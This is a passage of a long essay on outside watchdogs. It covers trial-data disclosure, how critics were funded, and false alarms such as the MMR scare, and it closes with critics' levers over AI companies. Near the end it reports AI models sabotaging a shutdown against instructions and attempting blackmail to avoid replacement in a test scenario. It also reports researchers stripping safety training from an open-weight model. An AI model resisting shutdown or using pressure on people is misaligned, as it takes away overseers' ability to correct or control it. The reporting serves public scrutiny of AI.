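In Europe, the EMA announced in 2010 that it intended to release clinical study reports once it had decided on a drug. It began publishing them in 2016 but suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023 after Brexit forced it to move from London. European law also requires a scientific summary and a plain-language summary within 12 months of the end of most adult trials, or 6 months for trials in children.

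Many sponsors ignore these rules. The FDA reported in 2026 that 29.6 per cent of trials very likely to fall under the American law had posted no results. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whom had used public money. It can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but Citeline (2026) notes that the reminders were not formal enforcement. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Because the FDA does not publicly track who is complying, researchers at Oxford University do it themselves on a website, the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*

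Compliance is worse in Europe. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study of trials in the EU's new register, the Clinical Trials Information System. Fewer than half had fully met the reporting rules on time. Some summaries left out the number of participants or the main result, and others had the data blacked out.

On 15 June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other health groups asked the EMA's management board to take up the problem. European regulators replied that they were planning a campaign to get sponsors to report on time. National regulators can punish companies and universities that break the law, but TranspariMED asks in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* when the first regulator will fine a company.

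Disclosure seems to work better when a regulator has ordered a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report from a society for regulatory professionals, covers research on the follow-up studies that the FDA requires, or agrees on with a company, when it approves a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs and had published most of the results. By contrast, BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026) reports that compliance in Europe was particularly poor for follow-up studies where posting the protocol and results was only recommended.

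A posted summary also contains much less than a full study report or patient records. GSK's website lets outside researchers apply for individual records, but many companies and universities share them only when they choose to. Medical journals ask authors for a data-sharing plan. Naudet considers this inadequate in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* because a plan does not oblige anyone to share.

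Reanalysts may also have fewer trials to work with. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 approvals have most often rested on one study. Nissen and Wolski had 42 trials and still could not settle whether Avandia causes heart attacks.

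## How watchdogs paid for their work and stayed independent

Checking a company's drug trials or questioning its engineers takes months of skilled work and brings in no money. As *Advice and Dissent* points out, scientists usually get their money from industry and the federal government, the institutions a watchdog may have to challenge. Even government agencies with no hazardous programme to defend were cautious. In 1971 the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, refused to support the campaigning magazine *Environment* but went on funding the uncontroversial *Science News*. It said its job was to support science in general, not to fund work on particular social problems. Watchdogs therefore needed other sources of money, and each source affected what they could do.

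### Salaries from another job

The cheapest arrangement was to keep an ordinary job and criticise in one's spare time. Hans Bethe opposed missile defence while a professor at Cornell, and Richard Garwin did so while working for IBM. The Union of Concerned Scientists also began this way. In *Henry Kendall* (1986), an American Institute of Physics oral history, Kendall recalls that by early 1972 he and Daniel Ford were running the group almost alone. They worked from home, borrowed a copying machine from the Audubon Society and paid small bills themselves.

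A volunteer with a secure post doesn't have to please donors, but he tends to get involved late. Primack and von Hippel thought that only a full-blown crisis would make a dedicated scientist drop his usual work. They argued that if outsiders had reviewed reactor safety a few years earlier, companies might have avoided the cost of refitting plants they had already built.

Academic freedom protects a professor's job but not his research grants, which often need renewal every year. During the dispute over plutonium pollution near Denver, an Atomic Energy Commission official told two local critics that he disliked seeing one federal agency criticise another. He asked if they would mind his raising it with the Commerce Department, which employed them, and the National Science Foundation, which funded the scientist who had made their measurements. In 1969 California's chief deputy attorney general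 complained that he could not find a university petroleum engineer to testify against four oil companies over a spill at Santa Barbara.

The experts who know an industry best are often the least free to criticise it. Kendall, a particle physicist, could criticise reactor safety without risking his career. A nuclear engineering graduate student who had been helping him dropped out after learning that a critic would have no future in that field.

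### Donations from members

The cooling hearings cost more than volunteers could pay. One woman in New York supplied much of the Union's early money, and foundations helped once it had to hire a lawyer. In the mid-1970s the Union became a formal tax-exempt organisation, hired a political fundraiser and began mailing appeals to the public. By 1986 it was mailing several million appeals a year. The average gift was $33, so losing any single donor would not do much harm.

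Public alarm also brought in members. Membership jumped after the Three Mile Island accident and grew even more in the early 1980s, when people feared a nuclear war. Kendall had always thought the arms race more important than reactor safety, but he had shelved a study of nuclear war in the early 1970s because the public was not ready for it. Physics Today's *Union of Concerned Scientists Turns 40* reports that the group's fights with the George W. Bush administration raised its profile and helped triple its budget in a decade.

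A group that depends on such surges has a reason to exaggerate. One restraint is that the Union's board, not its members, sets policy. Another is professional reputation. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* reports that surprisingly few public interest scientists exaggerate, because colleagues censure those who misrepresent the facts. Kendall believed that one serious technical mistake could ruin the group's standing. Neither restraint kept the Union from warning in 1971 that emergency cooling was likely to fail.

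The Union of Concerned Scientists refuses money from companies and governments. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* (2025), individuals account for 86.6 per cent of donations and foundations for 13.2 per cent. But "individuals" no longer means mainly people who send $33:

| | Members | Annual budget | Budget per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100,000 | $3.5 million | $35 |
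| 2009 | 80,000 | Almost $20 million | About $250 |
| 2025 | More than 100,000 | About $50 million | Up to $500 |

Prices roughly tripled between 1986 and 2025, while the budget per member rose about fourteenfold. Some of the difference may come from investments and other income, but much probably comes from large gifts and bequests. The percentages alone cannot show how much the group depends on a few rich donors.

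Not every group can fund itself from members' dues, either. The Century Foundation's *Organizing's Business Model Problem* cites a 2005 study of community organising groups, many of which work with poor people. Dues made up only 10 per cent of the average group's budget.

### Grants from the Ford Foundation

The first environmental law groups needed money before they could build up a membership. Paul Sabin's *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) describes the most prominent ones as funded mainly by the Ford Foundation, a charity endowed with Ford Motor Company shares. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, the foundation gave the Natural Resources Defense Council $410,000 to launch and a total of $2.6 million by 1977. It gave the Environmental Defense Fund $994,000 from 1971 to 1977.

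These grants paid for full-time staff, who could follow an agency's work for years. Charles Halpern and three other lawyers had started another of the groups, the Center for Law and Social Policy. In *Public Interest Law*, Halpern (1976) recalls that they worked from one lawyer's house for the first six months and nearly gave up several times. They received their first major grant from Ford a year after they began.

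Critics say that foundations like Ford set the agenda. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* argues that under McGeorge Bundy, who had come from President Johnson's White House, the foundation promoted legal strategies to advance liberal policies. Ford did influence how the groups were organised. SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*, an archival record, states that the Council's founding lawyers merged with a group of law students, mostly from Yale, on Ford's recommendation. But Ford seems to have chosen among other people's ideas more than it invented its own. The students had drafted their plan by November 1968, more than a year before the grant, and the Environmental Defense Fund was already suing over DDT in 1967.

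Foundations also attach more conditions to their gifts than members do. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' accounts for the year to September 2024, donors had restricted the use of about 87 per cent of the money from foundations and other institutions, compared with 10 per cent of the money from members and other contributors.

Relying on foundations made the law groups vulnerable to politicians. In 1969 Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, twice wrote to Bundy about Ford's reported plan to fund the new Council. The next year the Internal Revenue Service suspended the tax exemption of public interest law groups. Foundations would have stopped giving to the groups without it, but the agency backed down after six weeks of protest. The exemption also limited what the groups could do. After they won a case that held up the Alaska oil pipeline, the oil companies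 took the question to Congress and lobbied hard, while the tax rules, as Halpern complains, kept the environmental groups from lobbying at all.

The Council later found other supporters, and by 2007 individuals provided nearly 70 per cent of its revenue, according to Bridgespan (2007), a consultancy for non-profits. Bridgespan says this income, which was mostly unrestricted, let the Council keep working on issues after public interest had faded.

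### Readers who pay for test results

Consumers Union, founded in 1936, sells its findings to the public in the magazine *Consumer Reports* and had about six million paying members by the late 2010s. The magazine carries no advertising, so a carmaker cannot respond to a review it dislikes by withdrawing its ads. Consumers Union also buys the products it tests in ordinary shops and forbids manufacturers to use its ratings in their advertisements.

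Subscribers pay for information they can use themselves, such as which car to buy. Few people would subscribe to reports on a missile system or a reactor, because they don't choose either one and would benefit from a safer reactor whether or not they subscribed. Subscriptions are therefore unlikely to fund work on many of the hazards that most need a watchdog. Consumers Union helped fill this gap with some of its own income. In the early 1970s it paid $10,000 for a study of petrol additives by the new Center for Science in the Public Interest, whose whole budget was $20,000 in its first year and $55,000 in its second. The Center also sold popular books on food, and one of its founders had sold more than 25,000 copies of a guide to food additives by 1973.

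*Consumer Reports* has since begun earning commissions on some purchases that readers make through links on its website, which gives it a small financial interest in their buying something.

### Public money and legal fees

Intervenors in licensing hearings argued that the government should help pay for their work because it benefited the public. According to *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976), lawyers for a complicated case could cost more than $100,000 and expert witnesses another $40,000 or $50,000. In 1975 Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission $1 million to help groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemakings. To qualify, a group had to represent an interest that nobody else would represent adequately.

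This means critics don't have to find a rich patron, but it lets an agency decide which of its critics deserve help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a similar programme. Opponents said that intervenors contributed little and caused delay, but one of the Commission's own appeal boards observed that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues. The government's chief accounting officer ruled that the Commission could lawfully pay intervenors. The Commission decided against doing so in November 1976, and Congress later prohibited such payments.

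Another possibility was to make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. In the Alaska pipeline case, a federal appeals court ordered the oil companies to pay the environmental groups, whose lawyers had spent more than 4,000 hours on the case. The Supreme Court reversed the order in 1975 because no law authorised such a payment. Congress has since allowed fee awards in many kinds of case, including some against federal agencies.

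A watchdog earns a fee award by convincing a judge that it is right, while donations may depend on other things. But it gets the money only if it wins. Halpern warned that a firm that depended on fees would drift towards conventional cases it could win quickly. A long case about a new kind of hazard would look like a bad investment.

### When independence failed

The tobacco companies' research committee was an early example of an industry-funded body that presented itself as neutral. A more recent one is the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who told the public that lack of exercise contributed more to obesity than diet. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to start it. The group's website did not mention the company at first, and the group closed within months of the report.

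Genuine campaign groups have also taken money from companies with an interest in their work. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club accepted about $26 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the head of Chesapeake Energy. The money paid for a campaign against coal, which competes with gas in power stations. The club had its own reasons to oppose coal, so the gifts may not have changed its position on coal, but they made its support for gas as a cleaner "bridge" fuel much harder to trust. Some local members were fighting gas drilling at the time. A new director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement in 2010, but the public didn't learn of it until 2012.

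Cyrus Eaton's money caused a different problem for Pugwash. He sold no product that a test ban would affect, but he praised Soviet leaders in public and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. This helped opponents who called the conferences a communist front, and the organisers soon looked for other donors.

Scientists paid by a university or public body could also have private conflicts of interest. In 2006, a year after Richard Doll's death, the *Guardian* reported that the chemical company Monsanto had paid him consultancy fees for years, including $1,500 a day in the mid-1980s. In 1985 he had written to an Australian royal commission that there was no good evidence that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, which Monsanto made, caused cancer. His defenders replied that scientists rarely disclosed consulting work then and that he gave the fees to an Oxford college. This does not affect his studies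 of smoking, which other researchers repeated many times.

Cochrane, whose reviewers had pursued the Tamiflu data, was divided over its own rules on industry ties. It did not let drug companies sponsor reviews, but a minority of a review's authors could have ties to them. In 2018 Peter Gøtzsche, one of Cochrane's founders, and two colleagues said that a Cochrane review of vaccines against the virus that causes cervical cancer had missed relevant trials and that some of its authors had conflicts of interest. Cochrane's editors replied that the critics had greatly overstated their case. That September the board expelled Gøtzsche over his conduct, saying that this had nothing to do with his criticism, and four other board members resigned in protest. From 2020 Cochrane required at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last named, to have no ties to drug companies.

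### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A ban on industry money has the best evidence behind it. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. Companies may have picked scientists who already agreed with them, but a watchdog that refuses their money avoids that problem too. This evidence comes from review articles, though, and a campaign group might behave differently.

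Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. It lets outsiders discount a biased source, and it would have exposed the gifts to the Sierra Club years earlier. But people may not discount enough. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain and two colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not fully correct for it.

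The case for limiting what one donor may give and for drawing on several kinds of income rests mainly on reasoning and a few historical examples. Halpern wanted a national fund for public interest law but warned against making it the only source of money, however well-meaning its directors. The tax dispute of 1970 supports him, since one ruling threatened every group that depended on foundation grants. But a cap makes it harder to start a new group, which may have only one willing donor. The Natural Resources Defense Council, for example, would have struggled to start under one.

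### Who pays the AI watchdogs

The best-known AI watchdogs have different rules about taking developers' money. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do, said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on developers for that access. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, refuses money from the large companies building it.

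OpenAI paid Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, to create a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and had access to most of them. Epoch made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch apologised and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

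Few of these groups have a mass membership like the Union's. Most of the Future of Life Institute's endowment came from one 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. The largest funder in the field has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

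The Ford Foundation similarly still held Ford Motor shares in the early 1970s, while the Natural Resources Defense Council was using the foundation's grants to press for stronger air pollution law. But the foundation was selling those shares, and most of its grantees' cases had nothing to do with cars. An AI watchdog has only a handful of leading developers to watch, and its donors may own part of one. If it persuaded governments to slow those companies down, it could also reduce the wealth of the donors who fund it.

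## When outside critics were wrong or overcautious

Watchdogs that refuse industry money can still be wrong. Some outside critics raised false alarms. Others overstated a real hazard, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did when it said reactors' emergency cooling was likely to fail, and as Nissen and Wolski probably did with Avandia. Critics can also be right about a hazard but win a remedy that does more harm than good. DDT's defenders, for example, allege that restricting it worsened malaria.

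### Cancer from permitted radiation

In October 1968 Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Infant mortality had fallen quickly between 1935 and 1950 and more slowly afterwards, and he blamed fallout for the slowdown. His critics answered that antibiotics and other medical advances had caused the fast decline, so nobody should have expected it to continue.

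Walker notes that some of the most damaging criticism of Sternglass came from scientists who might have sympathised with him. Joseph Rotblat, who had challenged official figures on fallout in the 1950s, and Patricia Lindop extended Sternglass's trend backwards, which implied that less than a hundred years earlier every American infant had died. A Swedish scientist whose mouse experiments Sternglass had cited said the mice had received at least 1,000 times the dose a person could get from a nuclear test.

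Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, also checked the claim and put the toll at no more than 4,000 infants and 8,000 fetuses. He and his superior, John Gofman, then turned to nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for their laboratory, so they began as dissenting insiders.

Federal guidelines allowed the population to receive an average of 170 millirem of radiation a year, not counting natural and medical sources. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give people about 100 millirem a year. In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin estimated how many cancers the permitted dose would cause. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, sets out their arithmetic:

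1. Everyone in the United States receives the full 170 millirem every year, which adds up to about 5 rem by the age of 30.
2. Each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 per cent, so 5 rem raise it by 5 per cent.
3. The normal rate is 280 cases a year per 100,000 people, and 5 per cent of that is 14 extra cases.
4. Among roughly 100 million people over 30, this makes 14,000 extra cases a year.
5. Young children are more sensitive to radiation, which adds about 2,000 more.

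That comes to 16,000, though Walker gives the published figure as 17,000. They soon raised their estimate to 32,000 by assuming that each rem did twice as much damage.

Most specialists rejected the estimate. Gofman and Tamplin had no new data, and the human evidence came from people who had received about 100 rem or more, often all at once. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that the risk per rem was the same at very low doses (the linear no-threshold model). Many experts thought slow exposure did less harm because cells have time to repair themselves. Beyea reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that specialists used to think slow exposure was two to ten times less harmful, and later settled on about two. A statistician at the National Cancer Institute thought the estimate was ten times too high even if all its assumptions were right.

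The assumption about the dose was much weaker because the limits applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant, where only a small part of the population could live. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory said Gofman and Tamplin had assigned a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population".

The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the question. Its 1972 report, *Summary and Recommendations*, estimated that the full permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cases rather than deaths. But the Academy expected the growing nuclear industry to expose the average American to less than about 1 millirem a year. At that dose, the Academy's rate implies about 35 deaths a year, and even Gofman and Tamplin's higher rate implies only about 190 cases.

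Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of the risk per rem has held up better than their critics expected. Calabrese, who opposes the linear model, notes that official estimates about a decade later were about ten times lower. But in 2006 another Academy committee estimated that 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in 100. At 170 millirem a year, people reach 10 rem in about 60 years. With 3.6 million Americans born each year, exposure at that level would eventually cause about 36,000 cancers a year, slightly more than Gofman and Tamplin's higher figure. Scientists still dispute whether the linear model is right for such low doses. Gofman and Tamplin's clear mistake was to present the danger of exposure at the legal limit as a danger from nuclear plants, which released far less.

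The Commission tightened its rules anyway. In June 1971 it proposed that plants keep the dose at their boundaries to about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the legal limit of 500 for an individual. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a tenfold cut. The legal limit did not change, but the staff intended to enforce the new targets.

According to Walker, the Commission adopted stricter limits partly because its regulatory staff had begun work on them before the dispute and most plants could already meet them. The Commission also wanted to recover public trust, and it feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first. It had dropped a similar plan in 1970 because its congressional oversight committee objected, but it went ahead in 1971 despite the committee's opposition. Walker credits Gofman and Tamplin with helping to bring about that change, so their exaggerated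 warning contributed to a rule that cost little and further reduced a small risk.

### Did opposition to nuclear power cost lives?

The Academy also warned that protecting people from radiation should not expose them to "a worse hazard". Coal was the obvious candidate, because coal plants emit fine particles that cause fatal heart and lung disease.

The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal, after subtracting deaths from nuclear accidents. For 2000 to 2009, their estimate is about 76,000 a year, or roughly 170 for each of the 440 or so reactors then running. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a lower estimate, a 2010 finding by the US National Research Council that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused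 thousands of extra deaths a year, or some tens for each reactor. By either estimate, blocking a safe reactor could lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths over several decades if a coal plant ran in its place.

Some critics of the anti-nuclear movement think it did that. For *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter surveyed 274 people who influenced American nuclear policy in 1980. Ninety-five per cent of the outside experts wanted to continue developing nuclear energy. All 12 leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups wanted to halt it, although seven expected coal to be a major source of energy in 2000. Cohen and Lichter argue that a few dissenters had acquired "a kind of veto power" by winning over the public. But their survey measured opinions and could not show who had stopped the reactors.

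Two recent working papers give much higher estimates of the harm from the slowdown. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that without the Three Mile Island accident, the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths by 2020. They assume that the country would have built about 200 more reactors and that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. The second assumption is hard to believe, because even countries that kept building reactors have never run one much above 1,700 megawatts.

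Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the decline in reactor building after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States, though they warn against taking the global figure literally. They blame fossil fuel interests rather than outside critics. Fossil fuel companies gave more to American politicians after Chernobyl, and members of Congress who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against it.

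American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so neither that accident nor Chernobyl can explain why they stopped. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and then none for decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that 40 per cent of cancellations came before Three Mile Island, although utilities abandoned many more half-built plants after it.

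One reason was slower growth in demand for electricity. Utilities had planned for demand to grow about 7 per cent a year, which would double it in ten years. After the 1973 oil embargo, it grew less than half as fast, and at 3 per cent a year demand takes 23 years to double. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and they cancelled coal plants too.

Borrowing had also become much more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at the end of each year for ten years to build a plant. At 5 per cent interest, it owes about $1.26 billion when the plant opens. At 15 per cent, roughly what utilities paid in 1981, it owes $2.03 billion. Higher interest rates raised the cost of nuclear plants more than that of coal plants because nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build. Construction costs were also rising quickly, partly because the industry had scaled up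 its designs before it had much experience of running them.

Critics did add to these costs. In Cohen's 1979 study of construction permits, the delays associated with well-funded opponents raised a plant's price by about 10 per cent. New safety rules could also force companies to rebuild parts of unfinished plants, and every month of delay cost more when interest rates were high. But 10 per cent is small compared with the effect of high interest rates. American watchdogs probably caused some deaths from coal smoke by making reactors more expensive, but most of the cancelled plants would probably have failed anyway.

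Germany is a better example of the harm that opposition can do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a government facing a strong anti-nuclear movement quickly closed about half the country's reactors. These plants were already built, so high construction costs did not justify closing them. Makarin and colleagues cite a study that found that power stations burned more fossil fuel as a result, at a cost to society of three to eight billion euros a year, including the harm from air pollution.

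### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone breast implants in the 1960s, before the law required manufacturers to prove that medical devices were safe. In the 1980s doctors reported that some women with implants had developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, campaigned to get the implants off the market, and television programmes interviewed sick women.

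In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration restricted silicone breast implants mainly to women having reconstructive surgery, such as after cancer. It said, correctly, that the manufacturers had not shown the implants to be safe. But many people took the decision as proof that the implants caused disease. Juries awarded millions of dollars to individual women, and Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

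The case reports had no comparison group. About a million American women had implants, and some of them would have developed these diseases anyway. In 1994 Mayo Clinic researchers published a comparison of 749 women with implants and 1,498 similar women without them. Five women with implants and ten without had developed a connective-tissue disease, the same rate. The study was too small to exclude a large increase in risk, but larger studies soon had similar results.

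In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the research on silicone breast implants and found no convincing evidence that they caused connective-tissue disease or cancer. It also found that they often ruptured, became infected or caused painful scar tissue, and that many women needed further operations. The Food and Drug Administration let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006.

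The warning about connective-tissue disease was a false alarm, but the demand for better data was justified. Regulators later linked implants, mostly those with a textured surface, to a rare cancer of the immune system that the 1999 review had not identified.

### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of them said the symptoms had begun soon after the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

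Most British children received MMR at about the age when parents often notice the first signs of autism, so some would show signs soon after the injection by chance. To test for a link, researchers had to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. A 2002 Danish study of 537,303 children did so and found a relative risk of autism of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). Another Danish study, of 657,461 children, found 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) in 2019.

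In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had been working for a lawyer who was preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. Wakefield received more than £400,000 for this work. Ten of his co-authors then withdrew the suggestion that the vaccine might be to blame. In 2010 Britain's medical regulator found that he had acted dishonestly and struck him off the medical register, and *The Lancet* retracted the article. Deer also compared the article with the children's records and found that it had misreported their histories.

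By then the claim had already done harm. The share of English children who had received MMR by the age of two fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04, well below the 95 per cent needed to stop measles from spreading. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles in 14 years. Even though the claim had been refuted, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website in November 2025 to say that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism.

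### How many false alarms are too many?

Even a careful watchdog will raise many false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose 1,000 products come under suspicion and 20 are dangerous. A careful watchdog catches 90 per cent of the dangerous products (18) and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the harmless ones (49). A more sensitive watchdog catches 95 per cent (19) but wrongly condemns 20 per cent (196).

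| | Careful watchdog | Sensitive watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products caught, out of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Harmless products condemned, out of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 73% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of the careful watchdog's warnings are false, but it may still be right to act on all of them. Acting on all 67 prevents 18 disasters but means responding to 49 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than about 2.7 times (49 ÷ 18) as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 100 times as much, acting on the warnings prevents as much harm as 1,800 false alarms would cause, and causes the harm of 49.

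The same reasoning does not justify unlimited caution. The sensitive watchdog catches one more dangerous product but raises 147 more false alarms, so its extra warnings are worthwhile only if a missed hazard does more than 147 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a reactor meltdown near a city, but probably not of a food dye.

False alarms can also make people stop listening. If officials ignored one in ten of the sensitive watchdog's warnings, they would catch about 17 dangerous products, fewer than with the careful watchdog. Some false alarms are also directly harmful. The MMR scare wasted money and exposed children to measles.

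A second, independent check can remove most false alarms. If another team with the same error rates examines the careful watchdog's 67 warnings, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 real hazards but only two or three of the 49 false alarms. The share of warnings that are false will fall from 73 per cent to about 13 per cent. However, the check takes time and will miss one or two real hazards. When waiting is dangerous, a cheap and reversible precaution can reduce the risk until the check is finished.

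### How to tell sound critics from unsound ones

People at the time could not wait for history's verdict, but they could have looked for several signs.

Open data let others find mistakes quickly, though they don't prevent them. Sternglass drew a wrong conclusion from public statistics, and Gofman and Tamplin used published research, so specialists could dispute their reasoning within months. Wakefield's claims rested on confidential medical records, and exposing the flaws in those claims took years.

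A finding is stronger evidence when other studies replicate it. By 1964, nearly all the studies of smoking and lung cancer had found a link. Large studies of breast implants and the MMR vaccine found no link to the diseases blamed on them.

Government researchers shared many of the Union of Concerned Scientists' doubts about emergency cooling, which helped to distinguish those doubts from a scare. Sternglass, by contrast, lost the support even of people whose work he relied on. But insiders may stay quiet out of fear. In 1970 Tamplin lost 11 of his 12 staff, and Walker concludes that this was retaliation for his public criticism. The loss also made his and Gofman's claims more convincing to the public, though it had no bearing on whether the claims were true.

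How critics respond to objections is also informative. Nissen and Wolski asked for the data that could correct their own analysis, and the Cochrane reviewers withdrew a conclusion they could not check. Gofman and Tamplin, by contrast, doubled their estimate as objections accumulated, demanded that permitted releases fall to zero, and accused their opponents of dishonesty and incompetence. According to Calabrese, they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks to prepare for a congressional hearing and made little effort to get them through peer review. By 1979, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Radiation Fantasies*, Gofman was arguing that nuclear power should have no future, whether or not there were major accidents.

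## What levers outside critics of AI have in 2026

Critics of AI companies can use modern versions of most of the older levers. They can test products, write to regulators, help injured people sue, oppose building permits and sign public statements. But they seldom have a right to be heard. None of the main laws on frontier AI lets an outsider join a case as an intervenor and question the company's witnesses, as opponents of nuclear reactors could in the 1970s.

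### Tests, system cards and hidden models

Anyone can buy access to a released model and experiment on it without the developer's help. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind soon offered a less alarming explanation. When they made it clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, the model complied. Both sides could run the model themselves, whereas the argument over Tamiflu took years because one company held the data.

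Critics can do more with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2023 Palisade's researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders cannot inspect or alter them.

For private models, critics depend heavily on system cards, the reports in which developers describe their own safety tests. Some are frank. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of one fictional scenario, in which he was about to replace it. But developers decide which tests to run and report, much as drug companies decided what went into journal articles. They may also publish late. Google published a short safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty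 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise.

Outsiders know much less about how companies build their models and use them internally. The 13 developers in Stanford University's 2025 transparency index averaged 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them.

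Critics may also have lost a source of free expert opinion. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had instructed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models.

### Who can complain to the European Union

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand source code, model weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal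 proceedings.

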